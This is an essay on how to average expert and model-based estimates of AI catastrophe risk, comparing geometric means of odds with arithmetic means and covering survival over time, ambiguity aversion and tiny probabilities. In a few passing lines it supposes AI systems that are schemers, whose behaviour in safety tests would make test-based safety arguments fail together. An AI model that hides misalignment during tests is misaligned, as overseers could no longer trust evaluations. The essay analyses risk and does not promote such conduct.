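The choice of average matters little when forecasts are close together. Four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, ranging from 0.39% to 2.21%, have an arithmetic mean of 1.10% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.84%. The choice matters more when one forecast is extreme. If an outsider says 10% and an insider says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the insider said 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.33%.

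Advocates of the method see this as a strength, because the insider's extra confidence may reflect real knowledge. But the example assumes that the insider knows more, and an official who knew this could give the insider more weight under either method.

### Updating on new evidence

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean concerns how forecasts change with new evidence. Suppose both experts agree that a piece of evidence is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by four, so a probability of 1% becomes 3.9% and 90% becomes 97.3%. The official could combine the forecasts before or after this update.

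| Method | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 77.0% | 50.6% |

With the geometric mean, the order of averaging and updating on evidence makes no difference, and the group behaves like one person who follows Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Genest (1984) proved that only weighted geometric averages have it.

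The test keeps the experts' weights fixed, which is questionable, because the evidence also affects how much to trust each expert. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The first expert should have given it a 20.6% chance of appearing, and the second a 74% chance. An official who initially trusted them equally should now weight them at about 22% and 78%. With these weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is 77.0%, the same as if the official had averaged the original forecasts and then updated the result.

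Bayes' rule changes the weights of theories in just this way, so external Bayesianity is no reason to average odds across theories.

Unlike geometric means of odds, arithmetic means of experts' probabilities also always add up to 100% across mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility. Suppose one expert gives 90% to a catastrophe from loss of control, 1% to one from misuse and 9% to no catastrophe, while another swaps the first two figures. The arithmetic means are 45.5%, 45.5% and 9%, which add up to 100%. The geometric means of odds give 23.2%, 23.2% and 9%, which add up to about 55%. The official could instead take geometric means of the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 100%, but the chance of no catastrophe would then be 32%, although both experts put it at 9%.

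### Scores on questions with known answers

Much of the case for averaging odds is practical. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää and colleagues, 2014) combined the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and did even better after a correction that pushed it further towards 0% or 100%. An experiment by Seaver (1978), with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the two means, but the individual answers lay between 5% and 95%.

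A larger test used Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. The analyst took 847 settled yes-or-no questions, typically with about 80 forecasters each, and scored each average in two ways. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

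| Average | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds has the best score in every column, by small margins. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, since the arithmetic mean with those weights (0.122) beat the geometric mean without them (0.130).

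It is also unclear why the geometric mean scores better. It usually lies closer to 0% or 100% than the arithmetic mean does, so it will score better whenever a crowd is underconfident, even if it has no other advantage. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% in the following period.

One way to separate the two effects is to sharpen both averages by raising their odds to whatever power gives the best score. The two then had identical Brier scores, but the geometric mean of odds still had a better log score. This is weak evidence, because the analyst chose the powers and scored the averages on the same questions.

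The best average also depends on how forecasts are scored. If two experts forecast 10% and 50%, the arithmetic mean, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 over trusting one of them at random, whether or not the event happens. No other figure guarantees as large an improvement. For the log score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, about 0.11 over the same baseline. The log score penalises confident mistakes severely, so someone who prefers it already thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% is important.

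### Everyday questions and rare catastrophes

These results are weak evidence about risks far below 1%. The forecasts in the Metaculus test ran from 1% to 99%, so the test could not show which average works better when one person says 1% and another says 0.001%.

Years without a catastrophe would not settle the matter either. Suppose developers release a series of independent systems like the one in the five-theory example, for which the mean risk is 2.73% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.11%. One forecaster predicts 2.73% every time and another predicts 0.11%. On the log score, the second does better than the first by about 0.027 for each system that causes no catastrophe and worse by about 3.2 for each one that does. Even if 2.73% were right, there would be a 50% chance that the first 25 systems caused no catastrophe, and the second forecaster would then have the better record.

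People who forecast elections and wars also learn how accurate they were and can adjust, but nobody can do this for the end of human control. The tests therefore support averaging odds when many people with different information forecast ordinary events. Applying the method to experts' overall estimates of AI risk may be reasonable, but it extrapolates beyond those tests.

### Theories that exclude one another

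Even advocates of the geometric mean make an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. One gives the example of a researcher who estimates when transformative AI will arrive, first assuming that it will come from today's methods and then that it will come from emulated brains. The researcher should take the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, as in the mean risk, weighting each by the probability of its assumption.

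In the five-theory example, the weighted geometric mean of the odds is 0.11%, close to the median and about 25 times smaller than the mean. This estimate is too low, because theory E alone contributes 1.8% to the probability of catastrophe.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on differences between negligible risks. If the analyst lowered theory A's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the probability of catastrophe would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.11% to 0.017%. If A's risk were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, whatever the other theories implied.

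Experts often disagree about AI because they believe different theories, so in practice the two tasks overlap. If the expert who says 90% is sure that training produces schemers, and the one who says 1% is sure that it produces kludges, then averaging their estimates is averaging over theories, and the arithmetic mean is appropriate. If instead they have seen different evidence about the same question, the case for averaging their odds is stronger.

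An official can also do both tasks, first averaging the experts' odds to set each theory's weight and then taking the arithmetic mean of risk over the theories. Suppose two experts give theory E weights of 1% and 9%. The geometric mean of odds gives E a weight of 3.1%, and the arithmetic mean gives it 5%. If the other weights are scaled so that the total is 100%, the mean risk is 2.8% with the geometric mean and 3.9% with the arithmetic mean. The choice of how to combine the experts' weights then changes the answer by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 25 when the official averages odds across the theories themselves.

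### The estimate in "Dissolving AI Risk"

A dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* centred on the confusion between the two tasks. A health economist had entered the essay in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body. The fund had put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. It gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction.

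The author borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) had used on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen. The author adapted these steps and asked readers of three online communities for the probability of each one, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

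| Step | Average of all answers | Average of experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives exist to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
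| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Overall risk, asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. To account for disagreement among respondents, the author built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one picked at random for each question. About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which the author presented as the community's best estimate.

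The author's explanation was that low and high answers do not cancel out when people multiply probabilities. Multiplying four answers of 60% and one of 10% gives about 1.3%, and a further answer of 100% cannot raise it. The author argued that people who multiply their best guesses overlook this and so overestimate the risk.

The low answers produce many low-risk forecasts, but they cannot explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. When a computer draws the six answers independently, the arithmetic mean of the products approaches the product of the arithmetic means, however widely the answers vary. The author calculated both in reply to readers' questions, along with the results of keeping each person's six answers together.

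| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean at each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the synthetic forecasts | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean of each person's own product | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of each person's own product | 2.3% |

The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% comes from changing the type of average used within each step, and the fall from 9.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type used across the synthetic forecasts. The author interprets those forecasts as describing possible worlds, only one of which people live in. On that interpretation, the forecasts are rival branches, so the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean.

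### The two-coin objection

One critic made this point with an example. Somebody flips a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, and then flips the chosen coin. The chance that it lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 9.9% for heads and the same for tails.

This version of the objection failed because the author had averaged odds, not probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds for 99% and 1% corresponds to a probability of 50%, since the two are equally far from even odds. The critic then offered a case without that symmetry, in which a player wins $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads.

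The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%. The average gain from the bet is therefore 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0985, which is a probability of 9.0%. A player who believed that figure would expect to lose about $11 and would turn down a profitable bet.

Another critic argued from the essay's own figures that 1.6% is too low. About 7.6% of the synthetic forecasts put the risk above 35%. If 7.6% is the chance of living in such a world, those worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe.

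The analogy with the Fermi paradox fails for a related reason. Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average would be 5 billion, but it would not be surprising to find none, because the average number is not the probability of finding any. If God instead flipped a coin to decide whether the risk of catastrophe from AI was 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe would be the average, 18%.

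### Mixing one person's answers with another's

The arithmetic mean of 9.7% also has a weakness, because the computer drew each answer separately, as if optimism about one step were unrelated to optimism about the next. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, and the arithmetic mean is 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the synthetic forecasts contain several of Aida's low answers.

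Mixing the answers makes sense if Aida and Bjorn have unrelated reasons for each one, but much less sense if they disagree about something that affects every step, such as whether training gives AI systems goals of their own. The author called this the strongest objection to the method. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, mostly on the step about building safe systems, but the author did not think the correlations were large enough to change the conclusion. They do affect the arithmetic mean, which rises from 9.7% to 17.3% when each person's answers stay together, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

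The 1.6% figure was also sensitive to a few low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. The six-step structure also lowers the result, since someone who answered 50% to every question would get 1.6%. It leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a step.

### The author's reply

The author agreed that the arithmetic mean was defensible and kept only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. The author thought it more important that no single figure can replace the distribution. The average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but trousers made to that average would fit nobody. A funder should likewise prepare separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and pay for research to find out which it is in.

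The critics accepted this case for publishing the spread, but it does not justify the essay's headline result. The Future Fund had asked for probabilities it could treat as betting odds, and the essay's own data put that probability at 9.7% or more, which would hardly have changed the Fund's mind.

Another limitation is that the spread in the essay's synthetic forecasts measures how much respondents disagree, whereas a funder may need to know how much the possible worlds differ. Disagreement is at best a rough guide to that, because each respondent gave only one number for each step. Someone who answers 50% may think the result depends on luck, or may think the true figure is either 1% or 99% without knowing which. If everybody answered 50% for the second reason, the method would show no spread, even though every respondent thought two very different worlds were possible.

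### Averages of historical comparisons

The same choice of average changes the results of a project that doesn't rely on experts' opinions about AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. They include threatening inventions, defective products and the arrival of humans among other species. For each class, Freitas-Groff combined several estimates twice, once with a weighted arithmetic mean and once with a weighted geometric mean of odds. These are some of the results for a 50-year period.

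| What the figure measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of species made extinct by a newly superintelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 13 |
| Share of resources controlled by a newly superintelligent species | 5.99% | 0.0141% | 425 |
| Risk of human extinction, averaged over all the extinction classes | 3.75% | 0.0322% | 116 |

The widest gap, 5.99% against 0.0141%, concerns control of resources, not extinction risk. But the gap for extinction is also large, which is why the summary gives the mean prior for human extinction by 2070 as about 0.03% to 4%. The two ends of that range are the two averages of the same estimates, though a reader could easily take it for a range of evidence.

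The geometric means are low partly because of how Freitas-Groff produced the estimates. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. Humans may be exceptional, so Freitas-Groff also divided this figure by the number of great ape species (8), which gives 6.25%, and by the number of primate species (450), which gives 0.11%. All three figures are included in the average. Dividing by a large number barely affects an arithmetic mean that already includes the 50%, but it lowers a geometric mean sharply. For control of resources, the lowest estimate is below 1 in 10 billion. Estimates of exactly zero would have made the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced them with the next lowest figure.

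The right average depends on what the estimates represent. If exactly one comparison is the correct guide to AI and nobody knows which, the weights are probabilities and the arithmetic mean is the right average. If each comparison is a partial clue to the same underlying risk, a geometric mean is easier to defend, though three comparisons based on the same fact about extinct animals are not really three separate clues. A planner who wants the expected share of resources needs the arithmetic mean.

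Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and some of the averages are impossible. For instance, the estimates of AI's future share of the economy range from 34.3% to 69.3%, but their arithmetic mean is given as 30.5%, probably because of a mistake in the weights. An error of that size matters less than the choice of average, which changes the overall extinction figure by a factor of more than 100.

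## Decisions that need more than the mean

The argument for acting on the mean assumed a single decision, a known loss and fixed risk figures. Real decisions are often less simple. The same danger may return every year, and new research may overturn an estimate after a developer has acted on it. Some people dislike relying on odds they cannot check, and the size of the possible loss may be unknown.

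### Survival over many years

Suppose an analyst gives 90% weight to a theory on which the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, and 10% weight to a theory on which it is 10%. The mean risk in the first year is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.01%.

Only one of the theories is true, and it stays true for the whole century. The probability of surviving 100 years is 99% under the safe theory and about 0.003% under the dangerous one. Averaging these with the weights gives 89%, almost all of it from the safe theory. Applying the 1.01% risk every year would wrongly give 36%.

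| Years | Survival if the yearly risk stays at 1.01% | Survival averaged over the theories | Mean risk for the next year, after no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.92% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.4% | 0.38% |
| 50 | 60.2% | 89.6% | 0.016% |
| 100 | 36.3% | 89.1% | 0.010% |

The last column falls because each year without a catastrophe is evidence against the dangerous theory. After ten such years, that theory's weight has dropped from 10% to 3.7%.

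The constant-risk calculation can only understate the chance of survival. If p is the yearly risk under each theory, the average chance of surviving two years is the average of (1 − p)², which equals (1 − mean p)² plus the variance of p. The variance cannot be negative, so averaging survival across the theories never gives a lower figure than using the mean risk. The same is true over longer periods by Jensen's inequality, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a curve that bends upwards.

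The error can change which precautions look worthwhile. Suppose a precaution halves the yearly risk under both theories. Under the constant-risk calculation, survival over the century rises from 36% to 60%. Averaging survival over the theories gives a gain of only half a percentage point, because the dangerous theory's yearly risk is still 5%, which makes a catastrophe within 100 years almost certain. Cutting that theory's yearly risk to 0.01% would raise average survival by ten percentage points.

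Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, found the same pattern in economics. A discount rate reduces the present value of a future benefit just as a yearly risk reduces the chance of survival, and nobody knows the right rate for centuries ahead. Weitzman advises averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each rate) rather than the rates.

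In an invented example, discount rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely. At the average rate of 4%, $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $18,300 today. Averaging the present values at the two rates gives about $184,400, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. Over longer periods, the effective rate falls towards 1%, because the 7% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average. The mean yearly risk in the table falls towards 0.01% for the same reason. Britain and France already use discount rates that decline over time, as Cropper, Freeman and colleagues note in *Declining Discount Rates* (2014).

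Both results hold only if the unknown rate persists. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) states this condition for interest rates and uses two centuries of American data to estimate the size of the effect. If the theory of AI that applied were drawn at random again each year, the right figure for survival would be 36%.

A fixed yearly risk is also doubtful for AI, since developers keep releasing more capable systems. Ten years without a catastrophe from weak systems would be poor evidence about strong ones, so the weight on the dangerous theory should fall more slowly than in the example. The analyst would then need a separate risk for each year under each theory, but should still average the survival probabilities across theories at the end.

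### Estimates that will change

The mean is also not enough on its own when a later revision would be expensive. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Research Council panel's review, reports a result by Veneziano (1995) that the decision should depend only on the present mean hazard if that mean will stay constant over the life of a project. Otherwise, the decision should also account for how the mean might change.

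*Treatment of Uncertainty* illustrates this with retrofitting, or strengthening a plant after it is built. An owner pays a large penalty if the estimated hazard later rises above a regulatory limit, but gains little if it falls, because the money for construction has already been spent.

Suppose a planned building just meets the limit, and a study due in ten years is equally likely to raise or lower the estimated hazard by half. Extra strength costs 5 units now or 30 units later. The expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 30, or 15 units, so the owner should add the strength now, even though the present mean does not require it. If no new study were likely, the 5 units would be wasted.

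The relevant quantity here is how much research might reduce the uncertainty during the project, not how large the uncertainty is today. The panel did not advise engineers to calculate the future volatility of the mean, even for critical facilities, because the analysis would be too demanding.

An AI developer faces a similar choice when deployment is irreversible. In the five-theory example, suppose again that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, and that an experiment would show whether theory E is true. If the experiment rules E out, the mean risk falls from 2.73% to 0.96%. If it confirms E, the developer would not deploy. The table gives the expected gain from each choice, before subtracting any loss from delay.

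| Benefit of deployment | Deploy now | Never deploy | Wait for the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.27 | 0 | 2.95 |
| 2 units | −0.73 | 0 | 1.01 |

With a benefit of 4 units, deploying now is better than never deploying, but waiting is better than both unless the loss from delay exceeds 1.68 units. With a benefit of 2 units, an analyst who compared only deploying now with never deploying would reject a system that is probably worth deploying later.

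An analyst who is certain of a single theory with a risk of 2.73% has nothing to learn from the experiment, and so has no reason to wait. Two analysts with the same mean can therefore disagree about waiting without either making a mistake. The expected-loss argument still applies, but the options now include finding out more.

If the developer could withdraw the system safely, waiting would be worth less, because they could deploy now and reverse the decision if the experiment confirmed theory E. They could not do this if they lost control of the system.

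The prospect of learning more can be a reason for less caution today. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, conclude that when people expect to learn more, greater uncertainty about damage can either raise or lower the best level of protection now. In the five-theory example, the precaution that removes all the risk costs 1 unit, and it isn't worth that price if theory E is false. If no catastrophe could happen before the experiment finished, a buyer should therefore wait for the result. But waiting saves only 0.036 units on average, and a 0.04% chance of catastrophe during the wait would cancel the saving.

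### Aversion to ambiguity

The expected-loss formula treats a 3% weight on a theory the same as a 3% chance in a lottery. Many people treat them differently because they dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves.

Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate this with a version of an example by Ellsberg. Event A has a probability of 1/3, while B and C share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. A person may prefer a bet on A to a bet on B, which suggests they think B's probability is below 1/3. The same person may prefer a bet on "B or C" to a bet on "A or C", which suggests they think B's probability is above 1/3. No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, but both times the person chose the bet with known odds.

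*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) represents such preferences by averaging twice, with a curved function applied between the two averages. The calculation for the choice about AI has four steps.

1. Calculate the expected loss under each theory.
2. Apply a curve that penalises large expected losses more than in proportion to their size.
3. Average the results using the weights of the theories.
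4. Reverse the curve to find the certain loss that the person would consider equally bad.

With an exponential curve, the equally bad certain loss is:

(1/α) × ln(w₁e^(αL₁) + w₂e^(αL₂) + …)

Here w is the weight of a theory, L is the expected loss under it, and α measures the person's dislike of ambiguity. In the five-theory example the expected losses are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 60 units. If α is 0.05, the sum in brackets is 0.400 + 0.302 + 0.210 + 0.115 + 0.603 = 1.630. Its natural logarithm is 0.489, and dividing by 0.05 gives 9.8. This person would pay up to 9.8 units for complete protection, compared with 2.73 for someone who acts on the mean.

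| Dislike of ambiguity (α) | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.73 |
| 0.02 | 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 25.8 |
| Unlimited | 60 |

The bottom row is the older rule, which judges each option by the theory under which it does worst. Klibanoff and colleagues regard α as a matter of taste, separate from the person's beliefs. They defend the distinction with the example of a manager whose experts give different probabilities. The manager's best guess may be that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but the manager has much less evidence for that figure than for a 20% chance in a known lottery.

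The method has the same weakness as percentiles, because the answer depends on what the analyst labels as ignorance. If α is 0.05 and the analyst treats all the uncertainty as chance, the person would pay 2.73 units. If the analyst assumes that unknown facts already determine whether a catastrophe will happen, the person would pay about 32.

Another objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can make a person refuse free information. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin to decide whether to install a system in the north or the south. Two theories have equal weight. Under one, the system is certain to cause a loss of 100 in the north and none in the south, and under the other, the reverse.

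Before the toss, the risk is 50% under both theories, so there is no ambiguity and the expected loss is 50. A person offered full insurance for 60 should decline. Once they see the coin, the risk is 100% under one theory and zero under the other. With α at 0.05, that is as bad as a certain loss of about 86, so they would buy the insurance whichever side the coin landed on.

The person can foresee this before the toss, when paying 60 still looks worse than an expected loss of 50, so they would rather not see the result and would pay up to 10 units to avoid it. Someone who acts on the mean would decline the insurance either way and have no reason to avoid looking. A defender of the model can answer that the person should make a plan in advance and keep to it, but they would then have to follow a plan they no longer liked. This is a serious problem for AI policy, where much of the work is gathering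 information.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected-value reasoning can produce extreme caution even without a dislike of ambiguity. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed this for a disaster whose possible size has no known limit, in a result he called the "dismal theorem".

The theorem concerns the value today of one extra unit of guaranteed consumption in the future.

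1. Future consumption is uncertain, and people have only limited data from which to estimate how widely it might vary.
2. If they knew the spread, extreme falls might follow a bell curve and be extraordinarily rare. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with a "fat tail", in which extremes remain more likely. On a bell curve, the chance of a fall of more than five standard deviations is about 1 in 3.5 million. On the fat-tailed distribution that replaces it when data are very scarce (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the chance of a fall that far out is about 1 in 490.
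3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. As the possible disasters become worse, its value rises faster than their probability falls.
4. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore infinite.

Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on what a society would pay to reduce the chance of its end. Valuing survival at 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at about 1% of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1%. But the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows how to set. More data would help once the minimum is fixed, but with any finite amount of data, a low enough minimum makes the answer as large as one likes.

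Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution is important but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Summers and Zeckhauser argue that not even human extinction should count as an infinite loss. If the loss has a maximum, the expected loss cannot exceed it. In the five-theory example, every catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, so the theorem does not apply.

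Without such a maximum, a very unlikely theory can still dominate the decision. For example, adding a theory with a weight of 1 in a million, on which a loss of a billion units is certain, raises the expected loss from 2.73 units to about 1,003. The discount rate can cause a similar problem. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman shows that a very small probability of a rate close to zero can make the expected present cost of climate damage grow without limit.

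One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He is partly responding to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment and relies on the victim admitting there is a tiny chance the promise is true. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues for ignoring such probabilities because evidence is seldom precise enough to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome.

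In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) object that whether a probability is small depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If an analyst splits theory E into 1,000 equally likely versions, each has a weight of 0.003%. A rule that ignores anything below 0.01% would then remove all of them, although nothing about AI has changed.

One way to repair the rule is to ignore only the best and worst outcomes, up to a stated total probability, except to break ties. But this makes the threshold far too important. Improving the lives of 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than improving one life with a probability just above it.

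Beckstead and Thomas also show that every solution to the problem has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for cutting the probability of receiving them by 0.1%. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything. Accepting every trade is reckless, while refusing one means that a tiny increase in risk outweighs any gain, however large. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

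Wilkinson (2022) defends the reckless side, which philosophers call fanaticism. The drawback of fanaticism, as Barrett describes it in *In Defence of Moderation*, is that people would have to spend their lives pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible.

### Whether a 3% weight is tiny

Theory E's weight of 3% is not tiny by the standards of this debate. It is 3,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that Beckstead and Thomas use as an illustrative threshold for ignoring a probability. Theory E contributes 1.8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, or about 1 in 56, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

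*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about AI in general. It answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. It adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

A critic can still argue that theory E deserves a weight of one in a billion rather than 3%. That would be a claim about the evidence, and the critic would have to justify such great confidence that the theory is false. Monton's rule cannot justify it, because the rule applies only to probabilities that are already very small.

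The effect of a decision can be tiny even when the risk is not. A government might reduce a 3% risk to 2%, whereas one person's donation might reduce it by less than one part in a billion. A donor who justifies that donation by the enormous value of humanity's future does face the problem of tiny probabilities.

### When the argument for a low risk is wrong

Very low estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

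P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's own estimate, so the possibility of error accounts for almost all of the risk.

Such flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left an important reaction out of their model.

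Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact. One study put the risk from an American collider at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

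A related safety argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival through billions of years of natural particle collisions. But observers exist only on planets that survive, so they would see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still found a very low risk, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

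Ord and colleagues calculated what a reader would have to believe to accept the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim a figure that low without a further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later applied this reasoning to the law, concluding that the chance of a flawed safety assessment mostly determines the upper limit on the collider's risk.

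Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

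The correction matters much less when the risk is already moderate. In the five-theory example, suppose the arguments for low risk under theories A and B each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and a theory's risk is 10% if its argument is flawed. Theory A's risk rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, so an analyst who was certain of A would have to multiply their estimate by 11. Theory B's risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The median doubles to 0.2%, but the mean rises only from 2.73% to 2.80%, because most of it already comes from theories D and E.

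Independent arguments can reduce the correction. An analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole used three such arguments, each of which applied if the ones before it failed. If theory A had two independent supporting arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, both would fail once in 10,000 cases, and A's risk would rise to just 0.011%. Developers who argue that an AI system is safe can try the same approach. But arguments that rely on the system's behaviour in tests are not independent, because they would all fail together if the system were a schemer.

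## What optimists and pessimists argue about under each summary

Published estimates of AI risk often reach the public as a single figure, such as the 10% reported in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, then wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

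Surveys of larger groups can seem to support or contradict such a figure, depending partly on whether the reader looks at the mean or the median.

### Means and medians in published surveys

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. Over four months, the participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their figures. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

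The middle 90% of the estimates behind those medians, excluding seven answers of exactly zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%. Converted to a yearly risk, the median was 0.013%, the mean 0.12% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%, so the mean was 9 times the median and 22 times the geometric mean.

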